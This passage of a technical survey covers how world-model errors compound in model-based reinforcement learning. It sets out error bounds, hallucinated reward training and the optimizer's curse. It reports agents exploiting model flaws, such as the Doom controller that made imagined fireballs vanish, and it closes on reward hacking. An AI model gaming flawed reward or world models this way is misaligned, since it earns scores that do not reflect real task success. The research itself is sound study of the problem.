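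Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, provide evidence for both sides. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in the state are relevant to this task, and the other six describe distractions. Two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. But planning succeeded 97% of the time with the first, whose errors were all in the distractions, and 37% with the second, whose errors were mostly in the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers.

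This supports leaving out details the task does not need. But Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that a colour, previously a distraction, showed which of two goals was safe. The ranking of the models reversed, although their total errors stayed the same. A model that left out the colour would have been ideal for the first task but dangerous in the second. The planner used the true reward function in both tasks, so the experiment tests only the effect of errors in the predicted states, not a learned reward.

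Predicting states does not guarantee that a model will work for new tasks either. *AnyGoal* (2026) moved the goals in several standard environments so that reaching them required familiar movements in unfamiliar combinations. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the model responded less to changes in the action where its training data were one-sided, which suggests that it had learned shortcuts. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that three latent world models could earn high rewards without modeling the dynamics accurately, particularly when they learned from images.

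Learning from rewards alone is reasonable for a single task with frequent rewards and a cluttered view. The case for also predicting states is stronger when rewards are sparse or the task may change. EfficientZero does both, using a consistency loss that doesn't require reconstructing images. The agent did worse on Atari without this loss, which is more direct evidence for the extra training signal than He and colleagues' results, since they did not compare different losses.

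## How do prediction errors add up along an imagined trajectory?

A planner adds up the predicted rewards along an imagined trajectory, and some of them will be wrong. A predicted reward can be wrong because the reward model assigns the wrong reward to a state or because the transition model predicted the wrong state. A wrong state usually does more harm because the transition model also uses it to predict the next state.

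### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how far these errors can distort a value estimate is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares V(s), the value of a policy in the real environment, with V̂(s), the value of the same policy in the world model. All rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and two numbers describe how accurate the model is:

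- ε_R is the largest difference between R̂(s, a) and R(s, a) for any state and action.
- ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the distance is 0.01.

The lemma is

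| V(s) − V̂(s) | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P Rmax / (1 − γ)²

The proof takes four steps.

1. Write the Bellman equation for both values: V(s) = R + γ E_P[V(s′)] in the environment and V̂(s) = R̂ + γ E_P̂[V̂(s′)] in the model. The subscripts show which transition probabilities the average uses.
2. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract γ E_P̂[V(s′)], which is the real value averaged over the model's next states. The difference splits into three parts: (R − R̂) + γ (E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)]) + γ E_P̂[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].
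3. Limit each part. The reward difference is at most ε_R. Real values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε_P of the probability changes their average by at most ε_P Rmax/(1 − γ). The last part is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value error in any state.
4. These limits hold in every state, so Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P Rmax/(1 − γ) + γΔ. Move γΔ to the left and divide by 1 − γ.

Suppose that Rmax is 1 and both errors are 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the reward term is 0.1 and the transition term is 0.9, while the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the terms are 1 and 99, and the largest possible value is 100. The effective horizon is ten times as long, the reward term is ten times as large, and the transition term is 110 times as large. The bound then equals the whole range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing, even though the model is wrong by only 1% at each step.

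### Linear and quadratic growth

The reason for the difference is easier to see in a plan of fixed length H without discounting. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its world model, gives the bound for this case:

value error ≤ H ε_R + ½ H (H − 1) ε_P Rmax

Each reward error enters the total once, so H rewards that are each off by ε_R change the total by at most H ε_R. A transition error can affect every later reward, which means H − 1 rewards for the first transition, H − 2 for the second, and ½ H (H − 1) in total. With both errors at 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the reward term is 0.1 and the transition term is 0.45 for a plan of 10 steps. For 100 steps, they are 1 and 49.5.

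The five-cell corridor shows the same difference. If the reward model predicts −2 instead of −1 for moving right from cell 2, the score of the plan right, right, right falls from 6.20 to 5.20. If the transition model instead predicts that this move leaves the agent in cell 2, the imagined agent never reaches the goal and the score falls to −2.71.

*Dual-Frontier* also includes an example whose error comes close to the transition term when ε_P is small. In the real environment, the agent receives Rmax at every step after the first. In the model, each transition has a probability ε_P of sending the agent to a state where it stays forever without reward. The transition error can therefore actually grow this fast. The largest possible return also grows with H, so as a share of that return, the reward error stays constant and the transition error grows roughly in proportion to H.

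The error grows more slowly when the only reward depends on the final state. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the value error by the error in judging the final state plus H ε_P, with the second term capped at 1. If a model instead predicts the final reward directly, without simulating the steps in between, the paper shows that the planning loss is at most twice that model's largest error, whatever H is. That error can still be large, since predicting the result of 100 steps at once may be much harder than predicting a single step.

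### Lobel and Parr's tight bound

With larger discount factors, the simulation lemma's error bound can exceed the largest possible value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this to the usual proof, which allows the model to misplace a further share ε_P of the probability at every step. Over a long enough horizon, these shares add up to more than 100%.

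Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the environment still have in common. After t steps, the two agree on at least a share (1 − ε_P)ᵗ. Within that share, the predicted reward is off by at most ε_R. In the rest it can be off by the full range, which they set to 1. Adding these errors up with discounting gives

| V(s) − V̂(s) | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P))

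With both errors at 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,111 | 257 |

The last row uses MuZero's discount factor on Atari. The new bound never exceeds the largest possible value. It also cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the environment, the agent stays in one state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it receives 1 − ε_R and moves with probability ε_P to a state with no reward. The transition error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε_P). With γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01, the discount factor falls to 0.9801 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

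The old bound is the best linear approximation to the new one when both errors are small, so quadratic growth is a good description only while H ε_P is well below 1. For an undiscounted plan of 100 steps, Lobel and Parr's new bound gives 37.2, and the old one gives 50.5.

An agent that acts on the model can lose twice the value error, as in the corrected version of Havens and colleagues' bound. *Dual-Frontier* gives a minimal example with two actions whose real rewards are 2 and 0. The model predicts 1 for both, so each prediction is off by 1, but an agent that picks the worse action loses 2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a safe planning horizon.

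These bounds are more useful for showing how errors grow than for predicting a particular agent's error. Training does not enforce the worst-case limits ε_R and ε_P, and a model with an average error of 1% may be completely wrong in a state it has rarely seen. On the other hand, every error in the example that reaches the bound shifts the plan's score in the same direction, while in practice some errors will raise the score and others will lower it.

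### Reward models on drifting states

Total variation distance is a poor measure when the states are continuous. If a robot arm always ends up at one position and the model predicts another with certainty, the distance is 1, whether the prediction is off by a millimetre or a metre. The simulation lemma then gives no useful guarantee, even for a model accurate to a millimetre. Other analyses measure how far the imagined state is from the real one, and assume that nearby states have similar futures and rewards.

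Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, give a bound of this kind. Their main subject is environments in the form of a network, with nodes such as agents, tools and tasks, but they also derive results for latent world models in general. The drift eₖ is the distance between the imagined and real latent states after k steps, and it satisfies

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L_F eₖ + ε_F

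ε_F is the largest error the transition model makes in a single step, and L_F is the largest factor by which the model can multiply the distance between two states in a step. Suppose ε_F is 0.01 and the first state is exact. After 20 steps, the drift is at most 0.09 if L_F is 0.9, 0.20 if L_F is 1, and 0.57 if L_F is 1.1.

The reward model receives the drifted state, so its error at step k is

reward error ≤ L_R eₖ + ε_R

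where L_R is the most the predicted reward can change per unit of distance. Even if the reward model is accurate to within ε_R in every latent state, its prediction can move further from the real reward as the trajectory goes on, because it is scoring a state further and further from the real one. With L_F = 1 and no discounting, the error in the return is at most

½ H (H − 1) L_R ε_F + H ε_R

This has the same linear and quadratic terms as before. The new factor, L_R, matters most for sparse rewards. When a ball goes from just outside a cup to just inside it, the reward jumps from 0 to 1 over a short distance. An accurate reward model must therefore have a large L_R, and a small drift in the ball's predicted position can make the model miss a reward or predict a false one.

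The formula is an upper limit, and Song and Cai's measurements show that drift need not grow. They tested six models on simulated networks and measured the error in predicted node states, not in predicted rewards. For five of the models, the median error was lower after 48 steps than after one. Their own model's error fell from 0.0017 to 0.0003, while the error of the sixth, a basic graph network, rose from 0.58 to 0.99. When the network's links stayed fixed, errors they injected quickly died away, which suggests that the dynamics bring nearby states closer together. Friction has the same effect on a pendulum, which comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts. In a stack of blocks about to topple, however, a small difference in position can determine the outcome.

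The drift comes from feeding each prediction back into the model. *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues, 2020) removes this loop with a network that takes the starting state, a future time and the settings of the robot's controller, and directly predicts the state at that time. On robot tasks with stable dynamics, it was clearly more accurate than step-by-step prediction after about 50 steps. Because the network takes controller settings instead of a list of actions, a planner can use it to compare controllers but not arbitrary action sequences like those PlaNet samples.

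Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, also derive a bound with a learned reward model. They use it to work out how an agent should divide its data budget between transition and reward examples, assuming that the error of each model falls as a power of the number of examples. The bound is tighter when the transition model, the reward model and the policy all vary smoothly with the state.

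Timor and colleagues also show that random errors in the reward are less harmful. If the errors average out to zero, a policy trained with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, still receives the correct update on average. The noise makes individual updates less reliable, but averaging over more imagined trajectories reduces this effect. The result applies better to noisy reward measurements than to the mistakes of a trained reward model. A trained model makes the same error each time it scores the same state, so more trajectories don't average the error away.

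### Imagined states that could never occur

Song and Cai's bound assumes that every latent state has a true reward to compare the prediction with. But a transition model can predict a latent state that the real dynamics could not have produced from the current state and action. *MEND* (2026) calls such states "hallucinated", and no amount of experience contains a reward for them.

The problem appears in systems that score generated images. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, an agent collected apples that sometimes partly faded in and out of the imagined frames, and the predicted rewards fluctuated with them. The reward model also made mistakes, and in rare cases it did not respond to an apple in plain view, but the researchers suspected that most of the difficulty came from the dynamics model. A partly rendered apple is hard for any reward model to score because it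 could be a real apple that the dynamics model drew badly or no apple at all.

*WoVR* describes the opposite error in generated video of robots. In long imagined trajectories, early mistakes can lead to scenes that look plausible but are physically wrong, and the reward model may register a success where the real robot would have failed. A policy trained on these trajectories then learns to produce the imagined success.

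Value functions have the same weakness. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) illustrates it with Borderworld, a flat environment surrounded by a border that the agent can never enter. Moving west shifts the agent by the same amount almost everywhere, so a neural network may predict the same shift next to the border and place the imagined agent in the border itself. Real experience never corrects the value of a border state, so it stays close to its initial value. If that value is high, planning spreads it to nearby real states.

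### The Shooter game

Talvitie studied this problem in 2018 with a simplified video game called Shooter. The agent controls a spaceship that moves left and right at the bottom of the screen and fires bullets upwards at three targets. It loses 1 point for each shot, and earns 20 points for hitting a target's bullseye or 10 for hitting the target anywhere else. The target then explodes, and the shape of the explosion shows which reward the agent received.

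The transition model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small block of pixels around it in the current image. If the block is 7 pixels wide and 5 high, some pixels in the target are too far from the bullet underneath for their blocks to include it. The model gets these pixels wrong when the bullet hits, so the imagined image contains a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

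More data can't determine the right reward for this image, because the real game never produces it. A reward function can be right about every image the game can produce and still assign any number to the malformed explosion. For planning, the best reward is clearly 20, since the image stands for a hit on the bullseye. But that is true only for this model, and a model with a different flaw might produce the same image after a miss.

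Sorg and colleagues argued in 2010 that an agent with a limited model or planner may do better with a reward function other than the true one. Talvitie later specified what that reward function should predict and proved that predicting it accurately improves the plan.

### Hallucinated reward error

Talvitie's measure starts from two parallel trajectories. The same sequence of actions runs in the environment, giving real states s₁, s₂, …, and in the model, giving imagined states z₁, z₂, …, from the same starting state. The hallucinated reward error compares the real reward at each step with the reward predicted in the imagined state at the same step. Talvitie proves that over T steps

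value error ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E | R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ) |

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The proof is short. Each return is a sum of rewards, so the difference between the returns is the sum of the differences at each step, and the size of an average difference cannot exceed the average size of the differences.

No term in this bound measures whether the imagined states are correct. The conventional bound has one:

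value error ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E | R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(sₜ, aₜ) | + 2 Rmax Σ γᵗ E[ 1 − P̂(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ]

The first sum is the reward model's error in real states. The second adds a penalty for the probability that the transition model fails to produce the real next state. This matches the usual practice of training the transition model to predict states and the reward model to score real states.

Talvitie also proves that the hallucinated reward error is never larger than the conventional bound. When the imagined state equals the real one, both include the same reward error. When the states differ, the conventional bound adds at least the largest possible reward error, whatever the reward model predicts. The hallucinated reward error adds only the difference between the predicted reward and the real one, which is zero if the model predicts the right reward from the wrong state.

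For example, suppose the transition model in the corridor gives the agent's position as a decimal number, and predicts that moving right from cell 3 leads to position 3.8 instead of 4. The correct reward rule gives +10 for moving right from cell 4, which reaches the goal, and −1 for any other move. Moving right twice from cell 3 really earns −1 and then +10. In the model, the second move starts from 3.8, not cell 4, so the correct rule gives −1. The reward error at that step is 11, or 9.9 after discounting. A reward model that predicts +10 for moving right from 3.8 removes this error, although the imagined position is still wrong.

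The result also gives some theoretical support to the Predictron and the Value Prediction Network, which do not predict observations. Talvitie notes that a model whose dynamics don't resemble the environment's might even produce the best reward predictions. But reward sequences can be much harder to learn than state sequences, particularly when rewards are sparse. Talvitie therefore kept the two training objectives separate. The transition model learns to predict states, and the reward model learns to correct for the remaining errors.

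### Training on imagined states with real rewards

The method extends an earlier algorithm of Talvitie's, Hallucinated DAgger-MC, which assumed a known reward function. It repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a starting state and action. Half of them come from following the agent's current plan, and most of the others come from a separate set of states that a good policy would visit.
2. Draw a sequence of random actions, and run it in the environment and in the transition model at the same time.
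3. At each step, store the imagined state, the action and the real reward as a training example for the reward model. Ordinary training would store the real state in place of the imagined one.
4. Store the imagined state and the action, with the next real state as the label, as a training example for the transition model.
5. Update both models, plan again with them, and return to step 1.

In the corridor example, step 3 stores position 3.8, the action "right" and the reward +10, which is the example the reward model needs.

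The fourth step trains the transition model to return to the real trajectory after a mistake. Talvitie tested both this version and an older one, DAgger-MC, which trains the transition model on real states only. For each action, the planner runs 50 random continuations of 20 steps through the model and averages their returns, then picks the action with the highest average. Random shooting instead looks for the single best sequence of actions.

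### Three experiments

Talvitie tested three sources of reward. The first was a correct reward function, such as a programmer who knew the rules would write. It checks for the two explosion shapes at the three target positions and subtracts 1 for a shot. The second was a reward model trained on real states, and the third was one trained on imagined states. Both learned models used patterns of 3 by 3 pixels as input, which can represent the true reward exactly. The discount factor was 0.9, each round of training used 500 pairs of parallel trajectories, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 independent trials.

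These were the results with Hallucinated DAgger-MC:

| Version of the game | Correct reward function | Reward model trained on real states | Reward model trained on imagined states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate transition model | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than the correct function | About as good as DAgger-MC |
| Moving bullseyes | Much better than DAgger-MC | Better than the correct function | Best of the three |
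| Restricted neighbourhood | Failed | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

In the first version, the transition model predicts each pixel from a 7-by-7 block of pixels, which is enough for perfect predictions. DAgger-MC planned about as well as an agent with a perfect model. Hallucinated DAgger-MC learns from noisier data, and its occasional mistakes caused the correct reward function to miss some explosions. The reward model trained on real states happened to generalise to the flawed images, but its training did not ensure this.

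In the second version, the bullseyes move from side to side. The transition model receives only the current image, which doesn't show the direction a bullseye is moving. This should cause errors only in the bullseyes, but with DAgger-MC the errors spread along the imagined trajectory until it became useless, and planning failed badly. Hallucinated DAgger-MC kept the trajectories more stable. Training the reward model on imagined states helped both methods and even made DAgger-MC perform better than an agent that acts at random.

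In the third version, the bullseyes don't move, and the block of pixels is limited as in the example of the malformed explosion. DAgger-MC failed again, and so did Hallucinated DAgger-MC with the correct reward function. The transition model cannot draw a proper explosion, so the correct function never rewards a hit in an imagined trajectory. It still subtracts 1 for every shot, so firing in the model only loses points. The reward model trained on imagined states learned what a hit looks like in this transition model, and the agent then planned about as well as with a perfect transition model.

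This last comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper because it changed only the source of the reward, keeping the same planner and method of training the transition model. It also qualifies the earlier advice to write the reward by hand when possible. A hand-written rule is least reliable when it tests for an exact pattern that the transition model may fail to reproduce, and safest when it changes gradually with the state, such as one that rewards a robot's speed.

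### How far the result extends

The theory requires deterministic dynamics. Suppose that a coin toss gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Even in a perfect model, the simulated toss is independent of the real one, so their rewards differ half the time. The hallucinated reward error is therefore 0.5, although the expected return is correct. Training on the parallel trajectories would also teach the reward model to predict 0.5 for both sides, because imagined heads would be paired with real heads only half the time. Talvitie argues that the determinism requirement is less restrictive than it looks, since a complex deterministic environment can seem random to an agent with a simple model. Atari games are an example. But the argument doesn't cover environments with real randomness, such as a robot with unreliable motors.

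The actions must also not depend on the state. If they did, a policy might choose different actions in the real and imagined states, and the two trajectories would no longer be parallel. The action sequences that random shooting and PlaNet compare satisfy this condition, but DreamerV3's actor does not, because it chooses each action based on the imagined latent state.

All three experiments use one small game with a linear reward model. The algorithm must be able to reset the environment to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a robot. Talvitie also drew the exploration states from the optimal policy, which an agent facing a new task would not have. The results show that the mismatch between a flawed transition model and a correct reward function can ruin planning, and that the proposed training can repair it, but not how often the mismatch ruins planning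 in larger problems.

Some later agents train their reward models in a similar way. TD-MPC's reward model, like its value function, learns from real rewards paired mostly with predicted latent states. MuZero does the same over a few steps. The actions come from a recorded sequence, so they are the same in the model and in the environment, even though a policy originally chose them. DreamerV3's reward predictor instead learns from latent states that include a code for the real image, and is applied to purely imagined states only during policy training. The success of TD-MPC and MuZero is encouraging for Talvitie's idea, but these agents differ from DreamerV3 in many other ways. There seems to be no direct test that trains the same modern agent both ways.

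*HaWMPO* (2026) also uses parallel trajectories, but to train a network that predicts hallucination. It generates video from the recorded actions of successful and failed robot runs, then compares the result with the real recording. Four scores measure image similarity, depth consistency, motion consistency and picture quality. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average of the rescaled scores, so rescaled scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.25. The network learns to predict this number for new imagined video, and the method uses the prediction to adjust the reward.

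Talvitie's method would train the reward model to predict the real reward from a flawed image. *HaWMPO* instead estimates how reliable the image is, and does not need a real reward for every imagined step. But its four scores measure video quality, not reward accuracy. If a clip shows a gripper holding a block that has actually slipped out, it could score well on all four.

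## What happens when a planner searches for the highest predicted reward?

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return tends to pick one whose return the model overestimates. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model's errors happen to favour it, and the top plan among many usually scores well for both reasons. This overestimation happens even if the errors average zero across all the plans. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

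### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true returns follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's prediction for each plan is off by an independent error with the same distribution. The predicted returns then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning plan has an average predicted return of

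3.24 × √2 = 4.58

True returns and prediction errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the chosen plan's predicted return. That prediction is 4.6, but the plan actually returns 2.3. This is still far better than the 0 from a random plan, but less than the 3.24 from the best plan on the list.

If the true returns have standard deviation σ_G and the prediction errors have standard deviation σ_e, the fraction of the winner's predicted return that is real is σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²). With errors three times as large as in the example, the winner has a predicted return of about 10.3 and a true return of about 1.0.

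The number of plans matters as follows, with both standard deviations at 1:

| Plans compared | Predicted return of the winner | True return of the winner | Best true return on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With normal errors, a longer search keeps improving the real result, but by less than the model predicts.

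The same model would score the winning plan at 4.6 again, but a second model with independent errors would predict 2.3 on average. A designer who knew both standard deviations could correct the forecast by halving every score, but this wouldn't change the ranking or the chosen plan.

In practice the errors are correlated, because similar plans pass through similar states. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.5, all the plans share half of the error variance, and that half cannot affect the choice. The chosen plan then averages a predicted return of 3.97 and a true return of 2.65. In the extreme case, where the model overestimates every plan by 5, the planner still picks the best one.

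Correlated errors between similar plans can do harm when the planner searches in rounds, as PlaNet does. If the predicted reward for one action sequence is too high, it can pull later rounds towards similar sequences with the same error.

Rare, large errors have a greater effect. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has an extra error of +10, perhaps because the reward model predicts a success that would not happen. With 100 plans, the chance that at least one has this error is about 10%, and the chosen plan's true return averages 1.6. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63% and the average true return falls to about 1.0. In this example, searching ten times as many plans raises the predicted return but lowers the true return.

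The planner can overestimate its chosen plan's return even more if the reward model's errors have a power-law tail, which makes huge errors much more likely than a normal distribution does. With such errors, if the true returns are normally distributed and independent of the errors, a long enough search brings the chosen plan's true return back to the average for a random plan. Sparse rewards seem especially likely to cause large errors, since wrongly predicting a single success can add as much reward as completing the whole task.

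### Following the gradient

A planner that samples plans at random finds an error in the model only if one of those plans happens to lead to it. If the model is differentiable, a planner can instead calculate how the predicted return changes with each number in the plan and adjust all the numbers at once.

When plans have many dimensions, following the gradient can find much larger model errors than random sampling. A 12-action plan for the simulated cheetah, which has six motorised joints, contains 72 numbers. If the planner draws each number from a standard normal distribution, a typical plan has a length of √72, or about 8.5. Suppose the model's error is proportional to how far the plan extends in one particular direction, with a standard deviation of 1 over random plans. The largest error among 1,000 random plans is then about 3.2, while a plan of typical length that points exactly in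 that direction has an error of 8.5. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁷ draws to find an error that large, but the gradient of the error gives the direction directly.

A gradient planner follows the slope of the predicted return, which is the slope of the true return plus the slope of the model's error. Where the true return rises steeply, its slope may be the larger of the two. With a sparse reward, the true return is flat almost everywhere, so any slope the planner finds there may come entirely from the model's error.

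*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimising actions in a latent world model drives the model into parts of the latent space that it rarely or never reached during training, because nothing restricts the planned actions to the kind of behaviour in the training data. The method in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) adjusts the imagined states as well as the actions. It blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs, because small changes in those inputs can have large and misleading effects on a learned model's predictions.

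### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Search without gradients can also lead to bad plans. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare planning with the search for adversarial images, which a classifier confidently mislabels. To illustrate, they optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. They then tested whether planners do something similar with a world model's predictions.

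Their main tests used the cross-entropy method, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. The planner looked for the plan whose predicted final state was closest to a goal image. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the real simulator from the starting position, without replanning. These were the results on three tasks:

| Task | World model | Peak success rate | Success rate after 30 rounds | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
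|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (moving between two rooms) | DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | LeWorldModel | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom (moving between two rooms) | LeWorldModel | 80% | 77% | 7% |

The last column counts the problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not. Over the 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks, while the real cost reached its lowest point early and then rose. On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds and had fallen to 28% after 60. On all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

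On Wall, the planner was exploiting an error in the released training data, where some position labels did not match the images. Fine-tuning the world model on corrected labels raised success to 82%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions lay outside the range of the training data. Limiting every action to that range left the failure rate in the last column at 16%, so the planner must have found unfamiliar combinations of familiar actions.

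The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed at most 8%. The task made a large difference even with the same model and planner. With DINO-WM, the final plan failed 52% of the previously solved problems on Wall and none on two other tasks.

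The planner's objective in these tests was a distance between latent states, with no learned reward model, so the results measure how search exploits errors in predicted states. An agent that replans every few actions can also correct some mistakes that an agent following a fixed plan cannot.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known example of model exploitation comes from a policy trained inside a learned model of a video game. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a level of Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the agent. The game gives no explicit reward, so they defined the return as the number of time steps the agent survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 episodes.

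The experiment had five steps.

1. Record 10,000 episodes of random play.
2. Train an encoder to turn each image into a latent state of 64 numbers.
3. Train a recurrent network to predict the probabilities of the next latent state and of the agent's death.
4. Search for a controller with 1,088 weights that survives as long as possible in the predicted game. The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the weights and needs no gradients.
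5. Run the controller in the real game.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early attempts to train a controller inside a learned model of Doom, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the predicted monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the actual game. The controller could also read the recurrent network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

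They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predicted next state is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produces the most likely outcome. The average scores were as follows:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

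A random policy scored 210 in the real game, and the best agent on the public leaderboard scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the end of the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the learned game it trained in, which was harder.

At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have had a near-perfect score, so the search had little basis for preferring one over another, and the result is not a pure case of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example, since the controller had to move in a particular way to make them vanish, but Ha and Schmidhuber give no figures for how often this happened.

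The reward rule of one point per step survived was already correct, but the model failed to produce fireballs and the deaths they cause. The agent therefore earned points for steps it would not have survived in the real game. Raising the temperature helped, but Ha and Schmidhuber had to compare the settings in the real game to learn that 1.15 was better than 0.50, because scores in the learned game were higher at 0.50. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

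### Robots trained in learned simulators

A test of policies trained inside a learned simulator suggests a similar problem. The Robotic World Model is a network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, so that a walking policy can be trained on predicted motion. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the network from the released code, trained policies inside 33 versions of it, and tested the policies in a separate physics simulation.

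Every version that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in the physics simulation. One possible reason is that the training data, a released recording, contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. A second network predicts when an episode ends. It learns only from real states, but the policy encounters its predictions only in imagined ones. An imagined robot could therefore keep collecting reward after a real one would have fallen, much as the Doom agent survived without any fireballs to dodge.

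Differences between the physics simulation and the one that produced the recording cannot fully explain these failures, because policies trained inside the released model could walk in the physics simulation. The versions trained from scratch had little data. Their main training set had 7,991 recorded steps, compared with the six million the developers reported. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh did not test any policy on a physical robot.

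Li, Krause and Hutter, who developed the same system, had seen the problem earlier. Their *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025) subtracted a penalty from the reward when an ensemble of predictors disagreed. With a small penalty, the policy earned high rewards in imagination but failed badly on the evaluation dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) reproduced the setup and found that the gap between imagined and simulated returns shrank as the penalty rose. But a stronger penalty also lowered the imagined task reward, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better policy.

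An agent may not detect the failure if its value function was trained in imagination. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that agents without fresh experience of their own kept assigning high values to states even when their real returns were low. An agent that acts on its own mistaken predictions collects evidence against them, as in the corridor, but data from another agent may never include the move the new policy overrates. *WoVR* describes a related problem during training. As a robot's policy improves, its actions drift away from those the world model learned from, and the model's errors grow.

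An inaccurate model can still evaluate policies well if they were not trained in it. A later version of *WoVR* tested two robot policies on three tasks, with 120 attempts in the world model and 120 on the real robot for each policy-task pair. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97, which is encouraging, but there were only six pairs, and the researchers made the comparison before using the model for reinforcement learning. Training a policy in the model could change this relationship by steering the policy toward cases where the model is too optimistic.

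In some tasks, planning produces little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where an agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small across three seeds with ten test episodes each, probably because the planner looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. The researchers caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

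None of these experiments isolates errors in a learned reward model. The Doom agent's return depended on predicted deaths, and the ANYmal training code calculates rewards from the robot's state. *WoVR* does use a learned classifier to reward success in video generated by a world model, but the world model can also cause a false success.

### Value inversions

Theory can say more about reward errors on their own. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared two reward functions in the same environment. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in the same way, for two transition models with the same reward function. Both are cases of a value inversion. If J(π) is the real expected return of policy π and Ĵ(π) is the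 return the model predicts, a value inversion is a pair of policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The corridor with one wrong reward contains an inversion, because the model scores the plan left, right, right above the path to the goal.

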